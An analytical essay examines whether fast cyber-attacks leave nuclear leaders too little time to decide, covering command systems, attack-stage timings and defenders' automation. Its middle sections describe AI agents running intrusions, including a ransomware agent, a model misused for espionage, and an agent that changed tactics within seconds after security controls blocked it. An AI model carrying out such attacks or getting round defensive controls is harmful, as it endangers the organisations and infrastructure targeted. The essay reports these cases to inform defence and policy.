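# Machine-speed cyber-attacks and the time for human judgement in a nuclear crisis

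## The claim, and what nuclear command and cyber operations involve

Many analysts of nuclear risk argue that cyber-attacks, meaning hostile operations through computer networks, now move faster than people can respond without machine help. If such an attack targeted a country's nuclear forces, they say, that country would either automate its response or leave its leaders too little time to judge. The usual term for this pace is machine speed, which means that software acts and reacts without waiting for a person at each step.

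The argument has five premises:

1. Cyber-attacks run faster than people can respond.
2. An attacker can strike nuclear command systems in this way.
3. Such an attack shortens the time leaders have for a nuclear decision.
4. States respond to the lost time by automating the decision or delegating it.
5. Leaders who keep the decision for themselves judge worse.

The argument needs all of the first three premises but only one of the last two. Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, we can learn something about how fast attacks run from measurements of break-ins at private companies, but almost nothing about what a president would do.

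### Who makes the claim

The strategic-studies scholar James Johnson has developed the claim across several works. In *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, Johnson and Krabill (2020) wrote that AI-enhanced attacks on nuclear systems would be "almost impossible to detect and authenticate, let alone attribute" in the short time available for starting a nuclear strike. They noted that operators at North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. They expected this time pressure to push leaders towards escalation on incomplete and possibly false information. They also thought the growing speed of war was already leading states to adopt riskier launch postures. The essay touches on all five premises, though Johnson and Krabill conceded that AI's effect on nuclear security "remains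 largely theoretical".

Johnson's later work explains the psychology. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argued that information overload and unfamiliar technology worsen the human habit of fast, intuitive judgement, and that a third party could exploit this by tampering with early-warning data. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* links speed, precision and complexity to a loss of human control and so to a higher risk of escalation. It supports this with fictional scenarios of a US-Chinese conflict over Taiwan, which can show that a path to nuclear war is coherent but not how likely it is. In an article on military command, Johnson holds that AI cannot safely replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that its spread makes human involvement more important.

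*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says more bluntly that the case for faster decisions in cyber defence "isn't philosophical. It's arithmetic." Its main evidence is an industry tracker showing that the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first observed exploitation fell from a year in about 2021 to under a day in 2026. The article covers networks and conventional weapons but makes no argument about nuclear forces. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* does, warning that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems engineered to "compress the interval between detection and decision". It contrasts these systems with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's missile warning to be false. In that passage, the lost time comes from a state's own equipment, with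 no attacker involved.

The idea is older than the current interest in AI. In a study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that even well-maintained systems would remain open to attacks "much faster than human decision cycles can address", and that there "may be no alternative to autonomy" in missile, space and cyber defence. This is an early and explicit version of the first premise. The board proposed an automated system for defending networks, but it was discussing military and commercial networks in general and did not propose automating nuclear launch. Stephen Cimbala raised a related concern in 1999, about the tight coupling of sensors, assessment centres and response systems in nuclear warning. Schneider (2026) quotes his article while surveying the field in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*.

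Most writers on the subject conclude that cyber operations make nuclear use more likely. Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks too much of this literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber operations can do and how leaders would react. The studies of actual cyber incidents, war games and survey experiments that Schneider reviews mostly find that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. Few of those cases involved nuclear weapons, so the finding gives reason to doubt that conclusion but does not settle the matter.

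### What nuclear command does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The US system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). They include warning satellites, radars, fixed and airborne command posts, undersea cables and ordinary phone lines. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions.

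Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about friendly forces, other countries' forces and events of interest. In a missile attack, satellites pick up the infrared signal of a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Planning means writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. In force direction, command posts carry out the decision by sending orders to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Force direction also includes stopping an operation, disabling weapons and preventing unauthorised use. Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance that keep the forces ready.

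During a missile warning, monitoring, decision-making and force direction must all fit into the same few minutes, while planning and force management mostly happen beforehand. An attack on nuclear command therefore need not reduce the time for a decision. For example, corrupted maintenance software might leave a missile unable to fly, which would be very serious, but a president would have just as long to weigh a warning.

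Cortino and Murphy also describe a rule for the whole system, called "always/never". Forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. These requirements are in tension because more automation or wider authority to launch makes it harder for an attacker to block a valid order, but also creates more ways for an error to produce an invalid one.

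Much of the American NC3 system dates from the Cold War, and its replacement is digital. In *2026 on the precipice* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists expects the change to bring speed and resilience but also unprecedented vulnerabilities in the cyber, space and electronic domains. Most of the system also serves conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement, so an attacker may hit a nuclear link while aiming at a conventional one. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that a very large number of non-nuclear networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise. An attacker might therefore influence a nuclear decision without entering NC3 itself.

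Nuclear command systems differ a good deal between countries. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe vast, decades-old systems in the United States and Russia, a simpler and newer one in China, and centralised ones in India and Pakistan, where reliance on a few command hubs raises concern about a single point of failure. Most of the public evidence is American and does not automatically apply to other countries.

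### What a cyber operation is for

Cyber operations have three broad aims. Espionage copies information and leaves the system working. Disruption stops a system from working, for instance by wiping its data or cutting its power. Manipulation leaves the system running and changes what it shows.

Espionage does not directly shorten the time leaders have to decide. It is dangerous because a defender who finds an intruder often cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Johnson and Krabill report that Chinese analysts regard any infiltration of their country's NC3 as highly escalatory, even if it is only for spying, while Russian analysts tend to see their own network as isolated and relatively safe.

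Modern warning networks, at least, are hard to disrupt. Schneider argues that knocking out one sensor among many achieves little, and that an attacker would need a separate way into each type of sensor. The centres that process all the sensor data are more tempting targets because there are few of them. But they should have generators and manual backups, so an attack on a centre's power or cooling would probably not disable it for long.

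Schneider considers manipulation both the most likely and the most dangerous aim. As warning centres rely on more data and on algorithms that their operators understand less well, small changes could lead operators to distrust everything they see. Cross-checking between many sensors would still catch some false data, and Schneider notes that people have so far tended to be cautious about possible false alarms.

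### People in, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation sort systems by what the human does. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action. A cyber example is software that finds a flaw in a program, drafts a repair and waits for an engineer to accept it. The nuclear example is the launch order. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, quote the 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command, in which the command promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

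With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Defense Science Board describes air and missile defences with an automatic mode that engages targets unless the operator intervenes. A network defence that cuts suspicious connections while an analyst watches works the same way. In nuclear command, an example would be software that routes messages around jammed or damaged links under operators' supervision. Saltini and colleagues see a role for AI here because humans are "incapable of undertaking these tasks at machine speeds". They are surely right about routing, but such software would not decide which orders to give.

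When a human is out of the loop, no person takes part in the action. The Defense Science Board mentions Tutelage, an American system that by 2016 was inspecting more than three million packets of data a second on the military's unclassified network. People design and oversee such a system, but nobody can review each packet. The nuclear equivalent is a machine that launches retaliation by itself, and the nearest historical case is the Soviet Perimeter system. An article on automated launch in War on the Rocks explains that such a machine is attractive because leaders make a more credible threat when they limit their own ability to back down. However, a false alarm could then lead to a real strike.

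In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, US Air Force and Space Force officials rule out leaving the choice to use nuclear weapons to a machine. They insist on human involvement, but accept a person either in the loop or on it. A person on the loop who has seconds to object has much less control than a person in the loop, whose approval the system needs.

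The claim also depends on the word "unaided", which excludes anyone who works with software, and in nuclear warning that is practically everyone. In the late 1950s the United States linked its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks, whose name, Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, reflected its mixture of people and machines. Mishra and Reiner describe how missile-warning software today identifies a launch and its trajectory by fixed rules, then passes the result to human operators for validation. A newer American tool combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also calls existing early-warning technology semi-automated.

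Proof that unaided people are too slow would show only that they need tools, which they already have. An argument for automated launch must show that a person with good software is still too slow, or judges too badly to be worth keeping. The Cipher Brief makes the first of these points about cyber defence, where an analyst aided by software works at "augmented human speed, but human speed nonetheless". That is a fair description, but a person can be far slower than software and still have time to answer, so whether the difference matters depends on the deadline.

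### Two clocks

Network intrusions and missile attacks impose different deadlines. An intrusion can take seconds to hours, depending on the attacker's software and the defender's reactions. A missile's flight takes minutes, depending on its speed and path, and a faster intrusion does not shorten it. Cortino and Murphy put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at less than thirty minutes.

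The time left for a leader to judge, called decision time here, is what remains after other tasks have taken their share:

*decision time = time from launch to impact − (detection + assessment + consultation + transmission of orders)*

A cyber operation cannot change the first quantity on the right. It can only enlarge the ones in brackets, for example by hiding a launch for a while, making analysts recheck a doubtful reading, or breaking the link to an adviser. Cortino and Murphy describe this sort of harm when they warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, "causing confusion and slowing reaction times". The attack leaves the leader less time because it slows the defenders, and the speed of the attack itself has little effect.

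If one intruder takes five seconds to reach a warning computer and another takes five months, but both put the same false reading on the same screen at the same moment, the leader loses the same number of minutes. The slow route may be more realistic for the hardest targets. Schneider estimates that planting a flaw in the components of nuclear weapons would take many years of planning. Speed would matter more if the attacker's software could change the false data during the warning as operators tried to check it, because it would have to react within the few minutes before the missiles were expected to land. But such an attack is much harder than a quick break-in, and evidence of quick break-ins does not show that it is feasible.

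Johnson and Krabill link the speed of cyber-attacks to the time for a nuclear decision when they write about detecting and authenticating an attack within the time for a nuclear strike. Their three-minute figure is the time warning crews have to assess a possible missile attack, and crews would face that limit even without cyber-attacks. The limit matters most under a policy of launch under attack, which means firing after warning of incoming missiles and before they land. Shanahan points out that launch on warning may compress the timeline to minutes, while in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. A state that can retaliate with weapons that survive an attack does not need to decide before the missiles arrive, however fast its networks come under attack.

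## How fast each stage of a cyber-attack runs

A cyber-attack usually has five stages. The attacker finds a flaw in some software, prepares a way to use it, gains access to a first computer, spreads to others in the network, and produces an effect, such as stealing data or shutting something down. Some attacks skip a stage. For example, an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. Claims that attacks move faster than human defenders can respond usually refer to the last two stages, and the most dramatic numbers come from those stages.

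Most of those numbers come from companies that sell protection against attacks. These companies have unusually good data because they monitor customers' networks or investigate break-ins. They also have a commercial reason to stress speed, since a customer who thinks attacks take seconds is more likely to buy automated defences. Their figures are still useful, but it matters a lot which cases each figure covers.

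### Finding a flaw and preparing to use it

Attackers do not announce when they start looking for a flaw, so the time they take to find one is hard to measure, but people can count how many flaws are found. In a web summary of its annual *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) counts nearly 40,000 publicly recorded flaws in the first half of 2026 and says that AI is speeding up discovery.

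The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit (a working way to use the flaw), two skills that the announcement had not separated.

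Mythos Preview could often build an exploit that let an attacker run any code on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do. Mythos 5, which followed in June, was modestly better. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests of cyber skill into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

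The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of computing credits into the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI also looked at curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned many times. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

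Microsoft puts the median time from a flaw's discovery "in the wild" to a working attack at under 24 hours, and reports that the gap between public disclosure and first exploitation has shrunk to single-digit days. An industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief puts this second gap at under a day on average, probably because it counts different flaws. The gap is short partly because a software patch shows attackers where the flaw was. AI helps them work backwards from the patch more quickly, so organisations that install it late are in more danger than before.

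All these figures are for widely used software, whose flaws become public. They give little idea of how long an attack on purpose-built military software would take, because outsiders cannot download and study it.

### Getting in

Many intruders log in. In 82% of the detections that the security company CrowdStrike (2026) recorded in 2025, the attacker used no malicious software, relying instead on means such as valid passwords and approved connections between services. Weaknesses in how organisations check identity played a material part in nearly 90% of the cases that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team investigated (*2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, 2026). Other routes became more common between 2025 and 2026. The share of incidents that began with phishing messages rose from 7% to 23%, and the share that began with flaws in internet-facing programs rose from 15% to 24%, according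 to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026).

Attackers reach systems exposed to the internet within hours. Microsoft found that a newly started container, a packaged program that runs on cloud servers, met its first attempted attack after a median of 5.3 hours. But this is the speed of attackers who try many systems and will break into any that they can. An attacker who wants one particular network has to wait for a weakness there or create one.

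### Spreading and taking effect

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer they access to others in the network. CrowdStrike publishes a figure for it every year, and other companies measure slightly different intervals.

| Publisher | What it timed | Result | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to movement onto another system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Criminal intrusions in 2025 |
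| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft | 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier | Fastest quarter of over 750 major incidents |
| Microsoft | Break-in through a web-facing flaw to ransomware | As little as 24 hours | One criminal group, Storm-1175 |

CrowdStrike does not say in its announcement whether its 29-minute average is a mean or a median. A few very slow intrusions would pull a mean above the typical time. The company reports a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The 27-second figure comes from a single intrusion. No one explores an unfamiliar network by hand that quickly, so the intruder must have used software or known beforehand where to go.

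Palo Alto Networks writes that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", which its press release, published by KBI.Media as *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, specifies as the fastest 25% of intrusions between October 2024 and September 2025. Most intrusions in the sample took longer. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* reports the figure correctly, but BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* presents it as the time for attacks in general. The sample is also selective because it includes only incidents serious enough for the victim to call in outside investigators.

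In one intrusion from CrowdStrike's data, the attacker began taking data within four minutes of entry (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

Microsoft makes the broadest claim. Coker summarises it as AI having cut the time for stealing data, finding passwords and spreading through a network from days to minutes. In its web summary, though, Microsoft writes that AI is compressing parts of an attack "from days to seconds". The difference between minutes and seconds matters to a defender, but neither phrase comes with a number of cases or a typical value, so both are safer to treat as descriptions of a trend than as measurements.

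It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Palo Alto Networks credits AI with the drop from 285 to 72 minutes, but other things could also have changed between the two years it compared. The company's investigators found that wrong settings or gaps in security coverage had helped the attacker in more than 90% of cases. An intruder who can reach the whole network with one stolen account moves quickly even without AI.

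Fast spread is in fact much older than today's AI. On 25 January 2003 a self-copying program, or worm, called Slammer spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that in its first minute the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Starting from one machine, that gives roughly

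*infected computers = 2^(seconds ÷ 8.5)*

or more than a hundred after one minute. Growth slowed after a few minutes because the worm's own traffic had clogged the networks it was using. Even so, it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at least 75,000 in all. No defender could have stepped in during that time. Microsoft had published a repair six months earlier.

Slammer was a 376-byte worm that could only copy itself. It could not choose a target and carried no instructions to damage data, but the traffic it created disabled a safety display for nearly five hours at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio that was shut down at the time. The worm got in through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. So malware can spread at machine speed without AI, and a network that its owners think is separate may have a link they have forgotten.

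### Attacks that AI agents run

AI allows attack software to react to what it finds. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion. Claude's output exaggerated some results and included passwords that did not work, so the attackers still had to check it.

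In July 2026, Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described what he and his colleagues at the security company Sysdig consider the first extortion attack run from start to finish by a language model. The agent, which they named JadePuffer, entered an exposed server, searched it for passwords, and then attacked a second server that held a company's databases. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note.

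Sysdig's timestamps show that after JadePuffer failed to log in with an administrator account it had created, it took 31 seconds to work out a likely cause and send a correction. The login worked 11 seconds later. A person would have needed much longer to diagnose and fix the error. The agent was still far slower than Slammer, with gaps of 11 to 19 seconds between its steps. For an AI agent of this kind, machine speed means making a decision every ten or twenty seconds for hours.

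JadePuffer was not a skilled attacker. It relied on flaws that had been public for years, and it never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the note is a live wallet, but it is also a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Clark could not establish where the agent got the password for the second server. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks a person, and not a very capable one, was still directing the model. That is compatible with the agent having carried out every step itself, since a person could still have chosen the aim. A later intrusion linked to JadePuffer took longer. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised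 Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites Microsoft's account of 18 hours of activity that destroyed most of the cloud storage accounts the attackers targeted.

A more capable group soon used agents on a larger scale, through ARTEX, a free AI tool released in July 2026 that its developer said was for authorised testing of networks. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group was aligned with the Chinese government and broke into government, defence and aerospace organisations, among others, though Microsoft found that most of its attempts failed. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), various attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, and it needs little human input after someone sets the goal. Some intrusions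 went from first targeting to administrator access in under three hours.

This group also attacked ConnectWise, a company that supplies software for managing other companies' computers. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group's agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, the separate customer accounts on a shared cloud service. The FBI writes that the compromise enabled access to the tenants, but Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* mentions only attempted sign-ins. The rate is little more than one attempt per tenant per minute, which a person could manage against a single target. The agents' advantage was that they worked on all the targets at once, and they can work "around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays",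 according to Microsoft in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026).

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Microsoft, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help. The institute estimates that its own version of such a task would take a human about 20 hours. Another of its simulations, Cooling Tower, targets an industrial control system. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and that every other model tested had failed each time.

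The simulated company network had no defenders. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Models have improved since then. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft still sees few attacks run by AI, and finds that people give meaningful direction in most complex intrusions.

### Slow preparation and fast execution

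Most of the evidence so far comes from commercial networks and government offices that use the same software. Coker reports that government was the most heavily targeted sector in Microsoft's data, with 27% of attacks. But breaking into a ministry's cloud accounts is very different from reaching a military system cut off from the internet, and none of the published times come from attacks on such systems.

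CrowdStrike's breakout time covers only criminals, who hurry so that they can finish before anyone notices and move on to the next victim. States often want to stay inside a network for a long time. CrowdStrike reports that Chinese groups broke into devices at the edge of networks, such as firewalls, to keep long-term access for gathering intelligence. According to BusinessWorld, Unit 42's investigators also found groups from China, North Korea and Iran favouring a lasting hidden presence over quick disruption. Microsoft adds that states use access to critical infrastructure for pre-positioning, which means getting into place for a possible later attack. In 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years.

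The standard example of an attack on an isolated system is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially confirmed this. The security company Symantec found evidence that its makers were working on an early version by November 2005. Outsiders discovered it in June 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the code in on a device such as a removable drive. Symantec estimated that the later version alone took five to ten core developers about six months, and that they would have needed a copy of the plant's equipment to test it on.

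Parts of the Stuxnet operation were quick. One new version infected its first computer only 12 hours after it was built. Each burst of damage lasted less than an hour, but Stuxnet waited about 27 days between bursts and showed the operators normal readings in the meantime, so that the failures would look like ordinary faults. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organisation, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The attackers could probably have broken many of them at once, but they went slowly because they would have lost their access if they were discovered.

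In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists the time an attack takes among nine arguments that favour the defender. He also considers other scholars' propositions about cyber conflict, including that it moves at network speed tactically and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. If that is right, people who warn of attacks that take seconds and people who say serious attacks take years may both be correct, because they are timing different parts of the same operation.

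Slow preparation helps the defender because an intruder who stays for months can make mistakes and get caught. But a defender who has noticed nothing cannot assume there is plenty of time. A pre-positioned attacker has already found a way in, entered and perhaps spread. Only the effect remains, and software can produce it in seconds at a moment the attacker chooses.

### How far AI shortens the slow part

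AI helps with some jobs in the slow part of an attack more than others. It helps most with writing exploits, where the improvement is well documented. It also helps attackers search for flaws when they have the software to study, and sort through stolen documents or passwords. These jobs used to need scarce experts, and an AI agent can now do many of them overnight.

Other stages depend on things that are hard to get or on people who act at their own pace. An attacker needs to learn how a secret system works, obtain a copy of its equipment, and get code onto machines that have no connection to an outside network. A better AI model cannot make a technician visit the site sooner. Laboratory tests leave these stages out. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, as Epoch AI describes them, the tester places the agent on the network and gives it an objective. The agent therefore starts at a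 point that Stuxnet's makers reached only after long preparation.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operation against an isolated system takes 24 months, including four spent finding flaws and writing code. If AI does that work ten times faster, the operation still takes 20.4 months. AI would have to speed up the other work too to shorten the operation substantially.

There are two reasons to think it might. First, much of AI's progress in cyber work comes from practice, and Lohn points out that software can generate useful training data cheaply, including by playing against itself. An attacker with a realistic copy of the target could let agents rehearse on it thousands of times. Second, attackers could go through suppliers, which are among the more plausible ways into an isolated system. In the ConnectWise attack, agents took part in a compromise that used one company's trusted connections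 to go after many of its customers. In either case, the attacker would still need good information about the target.

The target may also change as the American nuclear command system goes digital. If the new system shares more software, suppliers and connections with ordinary networks than the old one, an attack on it could look more like the intrusions that security companies measure, and AI would then shorten more of the preparation.

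## Why human defenders fall behind, and which decisions can wait

An attacker may prepare for months, but a defender usually learns of the attack from an alert. Monitoring software detects something odd, such as an employee's account logging in from two countries within an hour, and adds a line to an analyst's screen. While the intruder keeps moving, someone has to notice that line, decide whether it is a false alarm, find out which computers and accounts the intruder has reached, get permission to cut them off, and then do so.

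### From an alert to a response

Analysts miss alerts partly because there are so many. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to AI rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. At that rate, an analyst has to go through about 17 alerts to find one genuine risk, though the rate may be different for other kinds of alerts.

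Checking an alert and working out its scope also takes a lot of manual work. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that security teams still resolve two-thirds of threats by hand and spend most of their time sorting alerts and gathering data. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks think longer hours won't fix this and warn that teams will need structural changes to handle the workload (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*).

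Sometimes no alert appears for days. CrowdStrike's figures showed that most intruders use no malicious software, and an intruder who logs in with a valid password looks much like the employee it belongs to.

Disconnecting a computer can do harm, so an analyst often needs approval from whoever is responsible for the system, and getting it takes time. If a hospital disconnects a server that turns out to be clean, for example, its doctors lose access to their records unnecessarily. Lohn counts defenders' heavier bureaucracy and their need to keep systems running among the attacker's advantages.

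Large teams also have to coordinate. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* describes Locked Shields 2019, a two-day exercise in which 24 teams from 30 countries each defended the networks of a simulated country. While under attack, the teams had to keep services running, write threat reports at fixed intervals, and answer legal and press questions. The Swedish team alone used more than twenty chat channels, a wiki and email. Participants rated the difficulty at 4.3 out of 5 and the workload at 3.9. The article cites this as evidence that defenders were already at the limit of what people can coordinate before attackers had AI. That is plausible, but the organisers had fitted a lot of work into two days, and a workload rating does not measure how much time the teams needed.

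### When a response is fast enough

To contain an intruder on the first computer, a defender has to finish before the intruder moves to another one:

*detection + triage + authorisation + action < breakout time*

Detection here means the time from the intruder's first access until someone notices the alert. Triage includes ruling out a false alarm and working out the scope of the intrusion.

Suppose a team needs 5 minutes to detect an intrusion, 15 to triage it, 20 to authorise a response and 5 to act. These numbers are invented, but the breakout times in the table are CrowdStrike's average and fastest for 2025.

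| Response | Total time | Against a 29-minute breakout | Against a 27-second breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do every step | 5 + 15 + 20 + 5 = 45 minutes | Loses by 16 minutes | Loses |
| Software does the triage instantly | 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 minutes | Loses by 1 minute | Loses |
| Managers authorise isolation in advance | 5 + 15 + 5 = 25 minutes | Wins by 4 minutes | Loses |

In this example, changing the rules helps more than a better tool would. If managers agree beforehand that analysts may isolate certain computers without asking, the team saves 20 minutes. But no human team can stop a 27-second breakout, because nobody will have read the alert by then.

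A team that beats the average intruder by four minutes can still lose to a faster one, and it has already lost to an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a week, whatever the rules on authorisation. But a team that loses this race can still prevent much of the damage. Even in the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases, intruders took 72 minutes to steal data, so a team that needed 45 minutes would have arrived before the theft, though with more computers to clean.

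Stopping an intruder once may not be enough either. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an AI agent that broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation. Security controls blocked its first attempt to go further, but the agent switched tactics 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. A team that needed 25 minutes to respond to the second attempt would have been too late. CrowdStrike, which investigated the case, is now moving away from breakout time. Columbus lists six possible replacements, including the time it takes to revoke an agent's access and separate times for each stage of an attack.

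In December 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure. It too called for advance authorisation, along with faster containment and tighter access controls, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

### What defenders hand over to software

Defenders mostly automate blocking, isolating and patching. Blocking means refusing a connection or a stream of data. Simple blocking has been automatic for decades, because a firewall would be useless if a person had to approve every connection. Isolating a computer means cutting it off from the rest of the network so that an intruder cannot spread from it. Patching means repairing a known flaw, which helps most before an attack.

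US Army Cyber Command has so far used software more to find threats than to respond to them. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article the command published in June, describes two AI tools that work with Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's platform for network data. NimbusAI and GuardianGPT let soldiers question the data in ordinary language and turn the results into briefings for commanders. An officer who works on the platform told Garrett that soldiers used to dig through data to find a threat, but now assess one the software has already identified and decide how to intercept it. The tools therefore shorten detection and triage, while people still authorise and carry out the response. Garrett gives no response times, so the time saved is unclear.

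The Army also wants software to take over some defensive actions. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reported that the Army was asking companies for a system named IRON. The system would carry out seven kinds of defensive command, from temporary firewall blocks to patches. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* explains that it would act when an intruder's behaviour or another anomaly meets specified thresholds. Administrators could set and adjust how confident the software must be for each level of response, which is a form of advance authorisation. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". This was a request for proposals, so it isn't evidence that the Army can do any of this.

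Army Cyber Command also has AI agents that search the Defense Department's network for intruders every day. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that people were still responsible for all risk (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). By October the command had planned an entire team of agents to protect networks (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). A human was still in the loop for all of the agents' work, and a governance board was deciding which tasks they might later do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If that is right, people can keep control over such work and still finish it about ninety times faster. But this work was analysis,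 which can wait for a person's daily check, whereas containment often has to happen sooner.

Automated defenders also create risks. According to DefenseScoop, an Army official said at a conference that vulnerable agents would give attackers a new target. He cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model unintentionally attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* says that defences trained by trial and error can fail when attackers change tactics, and that attackers can sometimes make them falsely register success.

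### Actions that defenders can and cannot undo

The Army asked for two safeguards that make these risks easier to accept. IRON must have an "undo" function to reverse its commands and a "master kill switch" that stops its more serious pending actions within seconds. If the software blocks a harmless connection, someone can restore it, and the mistake wastes a few minutes of work.

Government advice on AI agents takes the same approach. Guidance published in May by CISA (2026) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advises organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). The Cipher Brief likewise calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects,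 because a single rule requiring a human in the loop applies equally to patching an isolated system and choosing targets for a lethal strike.

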